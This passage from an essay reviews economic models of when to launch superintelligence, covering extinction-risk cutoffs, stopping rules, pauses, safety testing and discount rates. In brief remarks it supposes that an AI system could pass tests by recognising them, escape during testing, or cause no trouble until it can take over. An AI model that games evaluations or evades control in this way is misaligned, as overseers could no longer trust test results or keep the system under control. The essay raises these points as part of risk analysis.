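People alive today also care about more than their own years of life. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's framing partly for this reason. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that policymakers might still act on. He also objects that the model counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. He guesses, without survey evidence, that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that they would not accept even 1%.

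Bostrom considers concern for relatives and thinks its effects roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but young people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive and leaves out the wish that humanity should continue.

One way to add that wish is to bring back K, the additional loss from extinction, and measure it in years of a person's own life. The cutoff becomes

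p* = (1,400 − 40)/(1,400 + K).

If K is 40, the person cares as much about humanity's survival as about the rest of their own life, and the cutoff with 1,400-year lives is still 94%. If AI adds only 20 years, setting K to 40 lowers the cutoff from 33% to 20%. If K is a million years, which is closer to an impersonal view, the cutoff is 0.14% even with 1,400-year lives.

There is little evidence about how large K is for most people. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, which suggests that K is above zero.

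Häggström also demands informed consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the risks can inform the choice whoever makes it. This defends the calculation but doesn't settle who should decide, because launching superintelligence, unlike operating on a consenting patient, would also risk the lives of everyone who had said no.

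### Doubts about 1,400-year lives

Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because AI might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young adults. But no one knows whether superintelligence would stop ageing, or whether everyone would get the treatment if it did. Even if a successful launch had only a 1-in-10 chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, life expectancy after the launch would be 176 years and the cutoff would still be 77%.

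The cutoff stays high because the model counts every extra year as equally valuable, so even a small chance of an enormous lifespan dominates the calculation. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although the model treats accepting and refusing as equally good. If extra years lose value as lives get longer, the value of lower mortality may have a ceiling, as the value of consumption does.

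The cutoff therefore depends heavily on how quickly extra years lose value. Bostrom takes a typical curvature of 0.26 from health economics, which would lower the 97% cutoff only to about 93%. A curvature of 0.8 would lower it to about 50%. People's choices about ordinary lifespans can't show how much they would value their thousandth year.

Other critics point out that medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. If ordinary research left people with 100 more years to live instead of 40, the cutoff would still be 93% if AI allowed 1,400-year lives. But if AI would add only 20 years and ordinary research could add 10 of those, the cutoff would drop from 33% to 17%. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would favour a later launch, though he said technical progress had so far been slow.

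The model also leaves out futures worse than death. Medicine that could make good lives last 1,400 years could do the same for lives of misery or servitude. If a launch has a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years that are as bad as ordinary years are good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97% to 87%. It falls by two percentage points for each percentage point of risk of this worse outcome.

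### Who would gain from an early launch

Old and young people have conflicting interests, which the average of 40 remaining years does not show. The table shows the build-or-never calculation for people with different numbers of years left.

| Years left without AI | Cutoff if AI gives 1,400 years | Cutoff if AI adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 67% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 60 | 96% | 25% |

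If AI would let people live 1,400 years, their current age makes almost no difference to the risk they would accept. If it would add only 20 years, someone with 10 years left would accept more than twice as much risk as someone with 60. Young people can also wait for better odds if AI becomes safer over time, but many old people can't. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer earlier launch dates. The poor have less to lose and more to gain, which is much the same reason as in Jones's model.

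Bostrom also argues from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If the worst-off gain most from an early launch, giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier. Bostrom says people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger and might therefore seem able to wait longer.

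The argument depends on how we measure who is worse off. If we measure by years left to live, the old are worse off, and the extra weight favours an early launch. If we measure by total lifespan, the result is similar in rich countries, because today's young people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, and those who are now about 80 will have the shortest lives. The result is unclear in poor countries, where many infants die. If we measure by years lived so far, the young are worse off, which favours a later launch. Bostrom rejects this last measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he sees no reason why the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim.

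He also rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond 70 adds little. On this view the old have little to gain and the young have a lot to lose, so the best date would be much later. He replies that long lives seem to lose their value because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which better medicine might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that very old people want to go on living, but not that another thousand years for them would matter as much as a child's chance of reaching 70.

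Another weak point is that Bostrom identifies the worst-off by the lives they would have without AI. If a launch fails, the children it kills will have the shortest lives, and a prioritarian who judges by how lives actually turn out would give their loss the most weight. The argument also requires the poor to share in the benefits. If new treatments reached a poor person with 35 years left so late that they added only 5 years, that person's cutoff for acceptable risk would be 12.5%, however long the rich lived.

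## How long to wait when waiting makes AI safer

In the build-or-never models, a launch is equally dangerous whenever it happens. If safety research reduces the danger year by year, the planner can also choose when to launch. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Bostrom builds a series of timing models on this trade-off, again counting only people alive today.

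### The stopping rule

Suppose that a launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and that this risk falls at a proportional rate k, so a launch at date t carries a risk of p(t) = p₀e^(−kt). People die at rate m₀ before the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The planner discounts future years at ρ. If the launch comes at date t, a person's expected discounted years of life are

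E(t) = [1 − e^(−(m₀+ρ)t)]/(m₀+ρ) + e^(−(m₀+ρ)t) × (1 − p(t)) × V, where V = 1/(m₁+ρ).

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is V, the value of life after a successful launch, reduced by the chance that the launch fails, the chance that the person dies before it, and discounting.

Now consider waiting slightly longer. Per year of delay, the person gains a year of ordinary life and a rise of kp in the chance of success, which is worth kpV. The cost is (m₀ + ρ)(1 − p)V, because the person may die before the launch and because the better years come later. The best date is when the two are equal:

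1 + kpV = (m₀ + ρ)(1 − p)V.

Solving for p gives the launch threshold,

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀ + ρ).

The planner launches at once if the risk is already below p*, and otherwise waits ln(p₀/p*)/k years for it to fall that far.

Bostrom derives the same formula in his appendices. One intermediate line has the sign of an exponent reversed, but this doesn't affect the result. He measures safety progress as the fraction of the risk removed each year, so his "10% a year" corresponds to k = 10.5% and his "50% a year" to k = 69%.

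With his life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, m₀ is 2.5% a year and m₁ about 0.07%. The table applies the rule to an initial risk of 50%, with no discounting.

| Rate at which risk falls (k) | Best wait | Extinction risk at launch | Share of today's people who die waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 0 |
| 3% | 4.1 years | 44% | 10% |
| 8% | 9.6 years | 23% | 21% |
| 10% | 9.5 years | 19% | 21% |
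| 20% | 7.7 years | 11% | 17% |
| 100% | 3.0 years | 2.4% | 7% |

The planner waits longest when progress is moderate. At k = 1%, a year's delay lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die, so waiting isn't worth it. At k = 100%, the risk falls so fast that the planner waits for a much lower level, but reaches it in three years. At around 8%, waiting is still worthwhile, but the risk takes most of a decade to fall far enough.

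Launching somewhat before or after the best date lowers life expectancy only modestly. At k = 10%, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and the best wait raises it to about 900. Launching after 5 years gives 866 years, and launching after 20 gives 807. Twice the wait given by the rule lowers life expectancy by about a tenth from its maximum.

Bostrom's tables cover other starting risks. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, Bostrom finds that the planner should launch immediately at an initial risk of 5%, wait eight months at 20%, and wait 14 years at 80%. At 50% a year, the waits are seven months, 2.6 years and 4.6 years. (One entry is wrong. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, the same as the entry beside it, but the formula gives about 31.)

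### How good the future has to be, and for whom

When the only alternative is never to build, an infinitely good outcome justifies any risk short of certain extinction. This no longer holds once waiting is possible, because a better future also means more to lose by launching before the risk has come down. Bostrom lets life after the launch be better as well as longer, and shows that even if it becomes infinitely good, the threshold can't rise above (m₀ + ρ)/(k + m₀ + ρ). At k = 10% and no discounting, this limit is 20%, barely more than the 19% in the table.

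Assuming that AI extends life by less has a much larger effect. If AI adds only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, m₁ is 1.7% a year and the threshold at k = 10% drops to 6.7%. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is then 20 years instead of 9.5. At k = 1%, it is 74 years instead of none, and most of the people the model counts would be dead by then. Bostrom describes the best delays as usually modest, but that depends on his assumption that a successful launch more or less ends death from old age.

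He also tries a version in which extra years lose value as lives get longer, life after the launch is twice as good, and the discount rate is 3%. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. The risk of extinction at launch is still 21%, which few people would call safe.

The rule looks very different to someone who cares about humanity's survival rather than individual lives. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the one-off risk of a launch against the state risk of a world without superintelligence. In Bostrom's summary, the best launch date is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If "safety" means the chance that the launch succeeds, this is the same stopping rule with the extinction hazard, β, in place of people's death rate, and the planner launches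 when the risk falls to β/(k + β).

Suppose that β is 0.1% a year, in line with rough estimates of the existential risk from causes other than AI. At k = 10%, the threshold is about 1%, and the wait from an initial risk of 50% is 39 years. At k = 1%, the wait is 170 years. In this example, a person's annual risk of death is about 25 times humanity's annual risk of extinction, so a planner who counts only people alive today has much more reason to hurry. If other technologies made the world more dangerous, a planner who also counts future generations would have reason to move faster too.

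### Going fast and then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until a superintelligent system exists. They can then examine the system itself, run it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", a period of rapid progress that slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

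His multiphase model has two periods, the time until the system is ready and a deliberate pause before its release. In one set of scenarios, safety work removes 5% of the risk a year during the first period. Once the system is ready, the annual rate is 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years, and 2% from then on. The table gives the best pause length for different starting risks, meaning the chance of catastrophe from launching today.

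| Years until the system is ready | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | none | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur because the assumed rate of progress drops at those points. Nobody has measured how long such fast progress would last. If the fast phases lasted five years instead of 1.3, most of the pauses would probably be longer too. The model gives a good reason to pause once the system exists, but the length of the pause depends largely on the phase lengths Bostrom assumed.

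He then lets the planner speed up the first period. If the system would normally take ten years to build and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Ten years of early safety work would remove 40% of the risk, but about 22% of people would die in that time. The 1.3-year pause removes 48% of the risk, and about 3% of people die during it. Building immediately and then pausing leaves a 26% risk of extinction at launch, compared with about 16% for taking the ten years and then pausing.

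Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should reach the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before full deployment. The case for hurrying is weaker when the starting risk is very high. With the same ten-year schedule and a 95% starting risk, the best launch date is no earlier than the date the system would be ready by default.

The plan also assumes that a finished superintelligence poses no danger before its release, since a catastrophe in the model can happen only at launch. If the system could escape during testing, or if someone could steal it, part of the danger would arrive at the start of the pause, before the safety windfall. Bostrom does allow for a more dangerous world by doubling the ordinary death rate during the pause. That shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months when the system is ready now and the risk is 20%. But this added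 danger comes from outside the system and ends with a successful launch.

By contrast, if ageing slowed by 90% within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom estimates that fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than would die in ten years at today's rates.

### Waiting for information

Researchers can also use a pause to learn how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's testing model, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the planner doesn't know which. Researchers run a test each time they remove another fifth of the risk, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner updates the risk estimate after every result and decides whether to launch or keep waiting.

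Before any safety work, the average risk is 50%. By the first test, that work has lowered it to 40%. A pass then lowers it to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%, because safe systems pass more often than dangerous ones. A planner will therefore launch much sooner after a pass than after a failure, which a fixed launch date would not allow.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause. In one scenario, it raises the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, where ordinary safety progress is faster, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. Expected utility rises by about 3 to 4% in both cases.

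In this model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails tests 80% of the time. Real tests may be less reliable. A system that behaved well only because it recognised the test would pass, and the planner would become more confident for no good reason. Bostrom also points out that testing is useless unless decision-makers are willing to delay when the results are bad.

Uncertainty about a technology's harms is a related reason for delay. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman conclude that an economy should adopt a powerful new technology gradually while it is still learning about the harm the technology could do. Learning is worth more when the harm is irreversible, because society can still adopt the technology later if it waits, but can't undo the harm once it happens.

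The earlier example shows why. Building AI at a 10% extinction risk scored 0.9 × 125 = 112.5, and not building scored 100. Suppose the planner could learn for certain whether the AI is deadly by accepting a delay that lowers the score by 2. The planner would then build the AI only if it was safe, for an expected score of 0.9 × 125 + 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 120.5. Waiting is better than building immediately, even though the risk is already low enough to justify building and the delay doesn't make the AI safer.

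This works only if people can learn about the danger without being exposed to it. Gradual adoption can reveal fraud, accidents or job losses while they are still small, but it may reveal little about an AI that causes no trouble until it can take over.

### Pauses in the growth model

Bostrom's planner is impatient because people are dying. In Jones's model without medical benefits, the reason not to pause is lost growth. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model, supposing that AI would raise growth from 2% to 30% a year at an extinction hazard of 1% a year, and that a six-month pause would lower the hazard to 0.95% or 0.9%. He finds that the pause slightly reduces welfare in most cases. It helps only when utility has low curvature and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the hazard to 0.9%. The gains reach 3.3% of the value of the future, compared with losses of around 0.4%.

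Houlden then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling by 10% or 20% a year while the pause lasts. In his original results, pausing was worthwhile only if safety progress was fast and either curvature or the discount rate was low. He issued a correction in August 2025 because the code had produced solutions that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. In the new version, pausing was worthwhile in more cases.

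A direct calculation with γ = 2, a discount rate of 2% and a hazard that falls by about 10% a year during the pause supports the correction. Without a pause, the planner runs the AI for 2.4 years at a total extinction risk of 2.4%. The best plan is to pause for about 14 years and then run the AI for six years, at a total risk of 1.5%, which raises welfare by about 1%. Even a six-month pause helps slightly with these inputs, so the losses in Houlden's six-month results also warrant caution.

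The 14-year pause is longer than most of Bostrom's because this planner has less to gain from hurrying. Consumption grows at 2% a year during the pause, and with γ = 2 people are already near the ceiling on utility. Houlden stresses that a pause reduces the risk only if someone uses the time for safety research.

### When another month lowers the total hazard

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), risk builds up during development rather than arriving all at once at launch. An AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research. Its current model carries a "state risk" that continues even if the company pauses development, while each advance to a stronger model carries a "transition risk" that a pause avoids.

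Let A be the total hazard still ahead, x the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w the monthly hazard from keeping the current model. If the company later resumes the same path at the same speed, an extra month of pause lowers the total hazard when

x × A > w.

Gan applies this to an 18-month period that begins with AI able to automate all software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. He takes the 75% chance of catastrophe over that period, equivalent to a total hazard of 1.39, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each month of research removes about 8.6% of the later hazard, so a month's pause at the start removes 0.119 and adds 0.002 from the model already in use. Shortly before month 16, pausing begins to add more hazard than it removes, because the current model is dangerous to keep using and there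 is little later hazard left to reduce.

With these numbers, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. But Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce exactly that result, again following the AI Futures Project's judgment, so the result is not evidence that a real pause would work as well. He says nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

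Gan's results also bear on Bostrom's advice to go fast and pause late. For a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety, an immediate start is best if safety research stays equally productive, and even if stronger models triple that productivity by the end of the period. A long wait, until about month 9, is best only if half of the early safety knowledge also becomes obsolete. The later pause then cuts the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate one. Gan doesn't count deaths from ordinary causes, which are Bostrom's main reason to hurry, so they address slightly different questions. But if the only goal is to make AI as safe as possible, Gan's results favor a late pause only when working on stronger models has a large advantage.

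If computing power keeps growing during a pause, the pause can reduce risk even when nobody learns anything from it. Without that growth, such a pause could only add danger. Gan assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, so after a year it has four times as much. When the company resumes, it spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with no progress in safety research, adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the wait and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. The chance of catastrophe falls by almost five percentage points. If the pause begins after about month 13, it raises the risk instead.

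That benefit depends on an assumption in Gan's model that may be wrong: that moving from one level of capability to the next is equally dangerous at any speed. If a faster jump is more dangerous, because people have less time to notice problems, catching up after a pause could make matters worse. This is the worry about an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power that allows a sudden leap when the pause ends.

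The extra computing power could also go to safety. Gan considers a company that spends a year entirely on safety research and then follows its original schedule a year late. It then needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. He uses this plan to test whether a regulator could promise to limit danger to about 5% a month across three companies and delay to no more than a year. No plan can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, but this one can if the research is at least 69% as productive. At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers get no service for the first 30 months.

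### How a pause could backfire

All these calculations assume that someone can order a pause and end it at the right time. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. His models fully include only one of them, longer exposure to existing dangers, and parts of two others.

One risk is pausing too early. In the multiphase model, a year of waiting before the system exists improves safety less than the first year of waiting afterwards. Bostrom also worries that people will decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one, which the model doesn't include. A second risk is that a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban. The models show how much people would lose if superintelligence never came, but they don't include the chance that a pause becomes permanent.

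He asserts the remaining eleven without modelling them. Badly designed rules could produce paperwork instead of safety. AI work could move underground or to less careful countries, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. A campaign could intensify competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance, and a treaty could lead to cheating or to conflict over accusations of cheating. A pause could cause a recession that makes people more hostile to one another. Enforcing a pause could require controls that lead towards totalitarianism. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, creating an overhang. Campaigners could turn to violence, provoke AI companies into sidelining safety researchers, or lose credibility if their calls are ignored and no disaster follows.

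Bostrom calls these dangers plausible but gives no probabilities, and acknowledges that a campaign could also do good, such as attracting money for safety research. Some of the dangers involve a pause that never really takes effect. If companies carry on elsewhere, the harm from the attempt depends on how much more dangerous the new developers are than the old ones, which later race models address.

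A pause could turn into a permanent ban. If the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, life expectancy is 700 years with an immediate launch, about 900 with a 9.5-year wait, and 40 if AI is never launched. The pause is worth attempting unless the chance that it becomes permanent exceeds about 23%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts less than four months and adds less than two months to life expectancy, so even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a permanent ban would outweigh the benefit.

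A planner who follows the stopping rule has no reason to keep extending the pause, because the threshold stays the same while the risk falls towards it. Real decision-makers may keep extending it anyway. Bostrom imagines that power always rests with people who are neither very old nor very sick, and who would personally gain from waiting a few more decades. After those decades, a new group in the same position takes over and has the same reason to wait.

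## How the discount rate changes the answer

A low discount rate lowers the extinction risk that the planner accepts in some models and raises it in others, because it gives more weight both to the future that extinction would destroy and to the benefits of AI. The direction depends mostly on whether AI would make the distant future permanently better or would only bring forward improvements that would have happened anyway.

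### What goes into the rate

The rate at which a planner discounts future welfare can depend on four quantities: pure time preference ρ, the death rate m, the birth rate b, and the extinction hazard M, which accounts for the chance that nobody will be left.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner work out how births, deaths and extinction combine for people with different concerns. The table adds ρ to their formulas. The last column sets ρ to zero, births and deaths to 1% a year each, and the extinction hazard to 0.2%.

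| What the decision-maker cares about | Discount rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Their own life only | ρ + m + M | 1.2% |
| The welfare of everyone alive at each date, added up | ρ + m − b + M | 0.2% |
| The average welfare of those alive at each date | ρ + M | 0.2% |
| The survival of their genes | ρ + m − b/2 + M | 0.7% |

A selfish person's discount rate includes the full risk of both ordinary death and extinction. Someone who values their descendants' welfare as much as their own loses nothing when one generation replaces another, so in a stable population their rate includes only the extinction hazard. The genetic case lies in between because a child carries half of each parent's genes, so a birth makes up for only half of a death. If births rose to 1.5% a year, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would have a discount rate of −0.3%. Later years would then count for more than earlier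 ones, and total welfare would be infinite.

If a model already multiplies future welfare by the chance that humanity survives, the discount rate should not also include M, because that would count the same danger twice.

None of these four quantities is an interest rate. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, separated the rate at which people discount money from the rate at which they discount welfare. An extra dollar does less for a richer person, so people who expect to be richer discount future dollars even if they don't discount future welfare at all. In modern notation, the return on savings r, the growth rate g and the curvature of utility γ are related by

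r = ρ + γg.

Suppose savings earn 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%. If γ = 2, rising wealth accounts for four of the five percentage points, which leaves a ρ of 1%. If γ = 1, it accounts for two, which leaves a ρ of 3%. The utility formula in the growth models already includes the effect of rising wealth, so a planner who set ρ to the full 5% would count that effect twice.

### Should later lives count for less?

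Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, wrote a paper that called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He nevertheless worked out what a constant rate would imply, using the example of one that halves the weight of welfare every century, or about 0.7% a year. In an after-dinner talk some years earlier, he had said that the eventual death of everything has almost no present value at compound discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports that the economist Ken-Ichi Akao reconciles the two by suggesting that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper was about the rate a society should use.

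Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. If someone shoots an arrow into a wood and it wounds a stranger, the stranger's distance makes no moral difference. He accepted that some later benefits can deserve less weight for other reasons, such as uncertainty about whether they will arrive. But he thought we should count each reason separately, since none grows at a fixed percentage a year.

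The best-known dispute over the value of ρ concerns climate change. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set it at 0.1% a year, solely to allow for the chance of human extinction, which at that rate is almost 10% per century. William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, used 1.5% and argued that the rate should match how people actually save and invest. Welfare a century from now counts about 90% as much as welfare today at Stern's rate, and about 22% as much at Nordhaus's.

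One argument for discounting is that the alternative demands very large sacrifices. Ramsey calculated that, without discounting, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, and admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. People may also reasonably care more about their own children than about strangers born centuries later. And a planner who ignores the public's impatience imposes a moral view that voters may not share.

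People's behaviour doesn't point to a single discount rate, though. *The Paradox of Doom* cites an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future at an average of 33% a year, whereas economists usually set the rate in models of whole economies at around 5%. Most of this evidence also concerns how people treat their own future, which is a poor guide to how they should treat other people's. And interest rates reflect small shifts of consumption from one year to another, which is a serious limitation when the possible loss is human extinction. *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's survey of the debate, lists this focus on small changes among the limits of the standard approach.

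Setting ρ to zero does not settle whether it is a loss if future people never exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains that Ramsey took the future population as given, which makes his problem what Parfit called a "Same Numbers" choice. Ramsey's objection to pure time preference implies that a person who will be alive in 2200 counts as much as one alive today, but extinction would mean that person never exists. Someone can therefore reject pure time preference and still hold a person-affecting view, as Bostrom does in his undiscounted calculations.

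### When AI makes people richer

In Jones's simple model, where all the growth and all the danger come at once, the discount rate cancels out. It matters once incomes would also have grown without AI. With log utility, 2% ordinary growth, 10% growth with AI and an extinction hazard of 1% a year, a planner with a discount rate of 4% runs the AI for 15 years, at a total risk of 14%. At a discount rate of 2%, the planner runs it for 10 years. At 1% or below, the planner never switches it on, because ordinary growth gives people too much to lose.

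The one-off gamble shows the same effect. Suppose that AI brings an immediate singularity but doesn't change death rates. If r now stands for the effective discount rate and g₀ for ordinary growth, Jones's formula for the risk cutoff is

p* = 1/[1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r].

With γ = 2, a year of life worth six years of consumption and ordinary growth of 2%, this becomes

p* = (1/7) × r/(r + 0.02).

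The table compares these cutoffs with those for an AI that raises growth to 10% a year.

| Effective discount rate | Cutoff for a singularity | Cutoff for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

At a discount rate of 2%, a future at the ceiling on utility is worth 350 units, 25 of which come from the singularity. At 0.1%, the same future is worth 7,000 units, but the singularity adds only 48. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so giving more weight to distant centuries increases the loss from extinction far more than the gain from AI.

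The cutoff for a singularity rises toward a maximum of 1/7, or 14.3%, as the discount rate becomes very large. Without ordinary growth, discounting would cancel out, as it does in the simple model, and the cutoff would be 14.3% at every rate.

With 10% growth, the cutoff rises with the discount rate to a peak of 5.7% at a rate of nearly 5%, then falls to 3.8% at a rate of 20%. It falls because fast growth takes decades to make people much richer, so a very impatient planner gives little weight to its benefits. A singularity brings its benefits immediately, so a higher discount rate never lowers the cutoff in that case.

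The curvature of utility, γ, also affects how much the discount rate matters. In Jones's model, lowering the effective rate from 2% to 0.55% reduces the singularity cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% when γ is 3. When γ is 1.01, the cutoff falls only from 93% to 91%, because the ceiling on utility is so far above today's level that ordinary growth would take an extremely long time to approach it.

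### When AI makes lives longer

Jones gets the opposite result when AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. A lower discount rate then raises the highest extinction risk a planner would accept. With γ = 2 and a singularity, this cutoff is 21% at an effective discount rate of 4%, 30% at 2% and 52% at 1%. These are the rates without AI, and the lower death rate reduces each by half a percentage point. Jones's most patient planner, whose rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, accepts a 91% risk of extinction.

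At a discount rate of 0.55% a year, a constant level of welfare that lasts for ever is worth 182 years of that welfare, and at 0.05% it is worth 2,000 years. A half-point change in the rate matters far more when the rate is already low. If AI cut mortality by only a tenth, the effects of richer and longer lives would offset each other at some discount rates. The cutoff would be about 12% at discount rates of both 4% and 2%, but 22% at 0.5%.

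The 91% figure depends on population growth. Jones fixes births as a share of the population, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. To address this, he gives a second example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. With no discounting, the planner would then accept a risk of up to 50%. The example supports his claim that patience can favour AI, but it also shows that endless population growth accounts for much of the 91%.

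If the number of births is fixed and welfare per person is constant, halving mortality gives a cutoff of 12.5% when ρ is 3%, 25% when it is 1% and 45% when it is 0.1%. A planner who counted only people alive today would reach the same cutoffs, because AI improves every later generation's prospects in the same proportion.

A more serious weakness is that Jones's model assumes people never reach the lower death rate without AI. Suppose instead that ordinary medicine would halve mortality a century later than AI would. With a fixed number of births, the cutoff falls from 25% to 16% at a ρ of 1%, and from 45% to 4% at a ρ of 0.1%. A very patient planner doesn't mind waiting a century for better medicine, so again has little reason to risk extinction. Jones's result therefore requires AI to make a lasting difference to how long people live.

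Bostrom's build-or-never model counts only people alive today, who can't wait a century. Even so, discounting greatly reduces the 97% risk he finds acceptable. The cutoff becomes

p* = 1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ),

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates without and with superintelligence. In the last column, each year after a successful launch is also twice as good as a year now.

| Pure time preference | AI gives 1,400 years | AI adds 20 years | 1,400 years, twice as good |
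|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 24% | 85% |
| 3% | 44% | 15% | 72% |
| 5% | 32% | 11% | 66% |

At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of 33 years, while the 40 years that people can expect anyway have a present value of 18. Most of the extra centuries count for almost nothing. Discounting lowers the figures in the last column less because life improves from the day of the launch.

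### The effect on launch dates

When the planner can choose a date, impatience can either lengthen or shorten the wait. Let q be the quality of a year after a successful launch, with a year now set to 1, and let k be the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The planner launches when the risk has fallen to

p* = [m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/q] / (k + m₀ + ρ).

The table gives the best wait in years for a risk that starts at 50% and falls at k = 10% a year.

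| Pure time preference | Life after launch no better | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.5% | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 3% | 11.6 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.2 |

If a successful launch makes life longer but no better, its main benefit is extra centuries far in the future. An impatient planner values those centuries little, while a failed launch could kill people now. Such a planner waits longer, so the risk of extinction at launch falls from 19% to 16% as the discount rate ρ rises from 0 to 3%.

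If life after the launch is twice as good, each year of waiting also puts off a large improvement, so an impatient planner launches sooner, at a risk of 26% instead of 20%. In Bostrom's account, discounting delays the launch in the first case and hastens it in the second, once the difference in quality is large enough.

Discounting shortens the wait if q is greater than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/k and lengthens it if q is smaller. For discounting to shorten the wait, life after the launch has to be at least 24% better at k = 10%, and about 81% better at k = 3%. This threshold doesn't depend on ρ, so people who disagree about the discount rate can still agree about the direction of its effect. AI able to cure ageing would probably improve life by more than 24%, so at k = 10% discounting is more likely to be a reason to hurry.

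If medicine had already ended ordinary deaths, impatience would be the planner's only reason to launch. With life twice as good after launch and k = 10%, the best wait would be 15 years at a ρ of 3% and 20 years at 1.5%. At a ρ of zero, the planner would never launch, because the gain from another year of safety work would always exceed the loss from delay.

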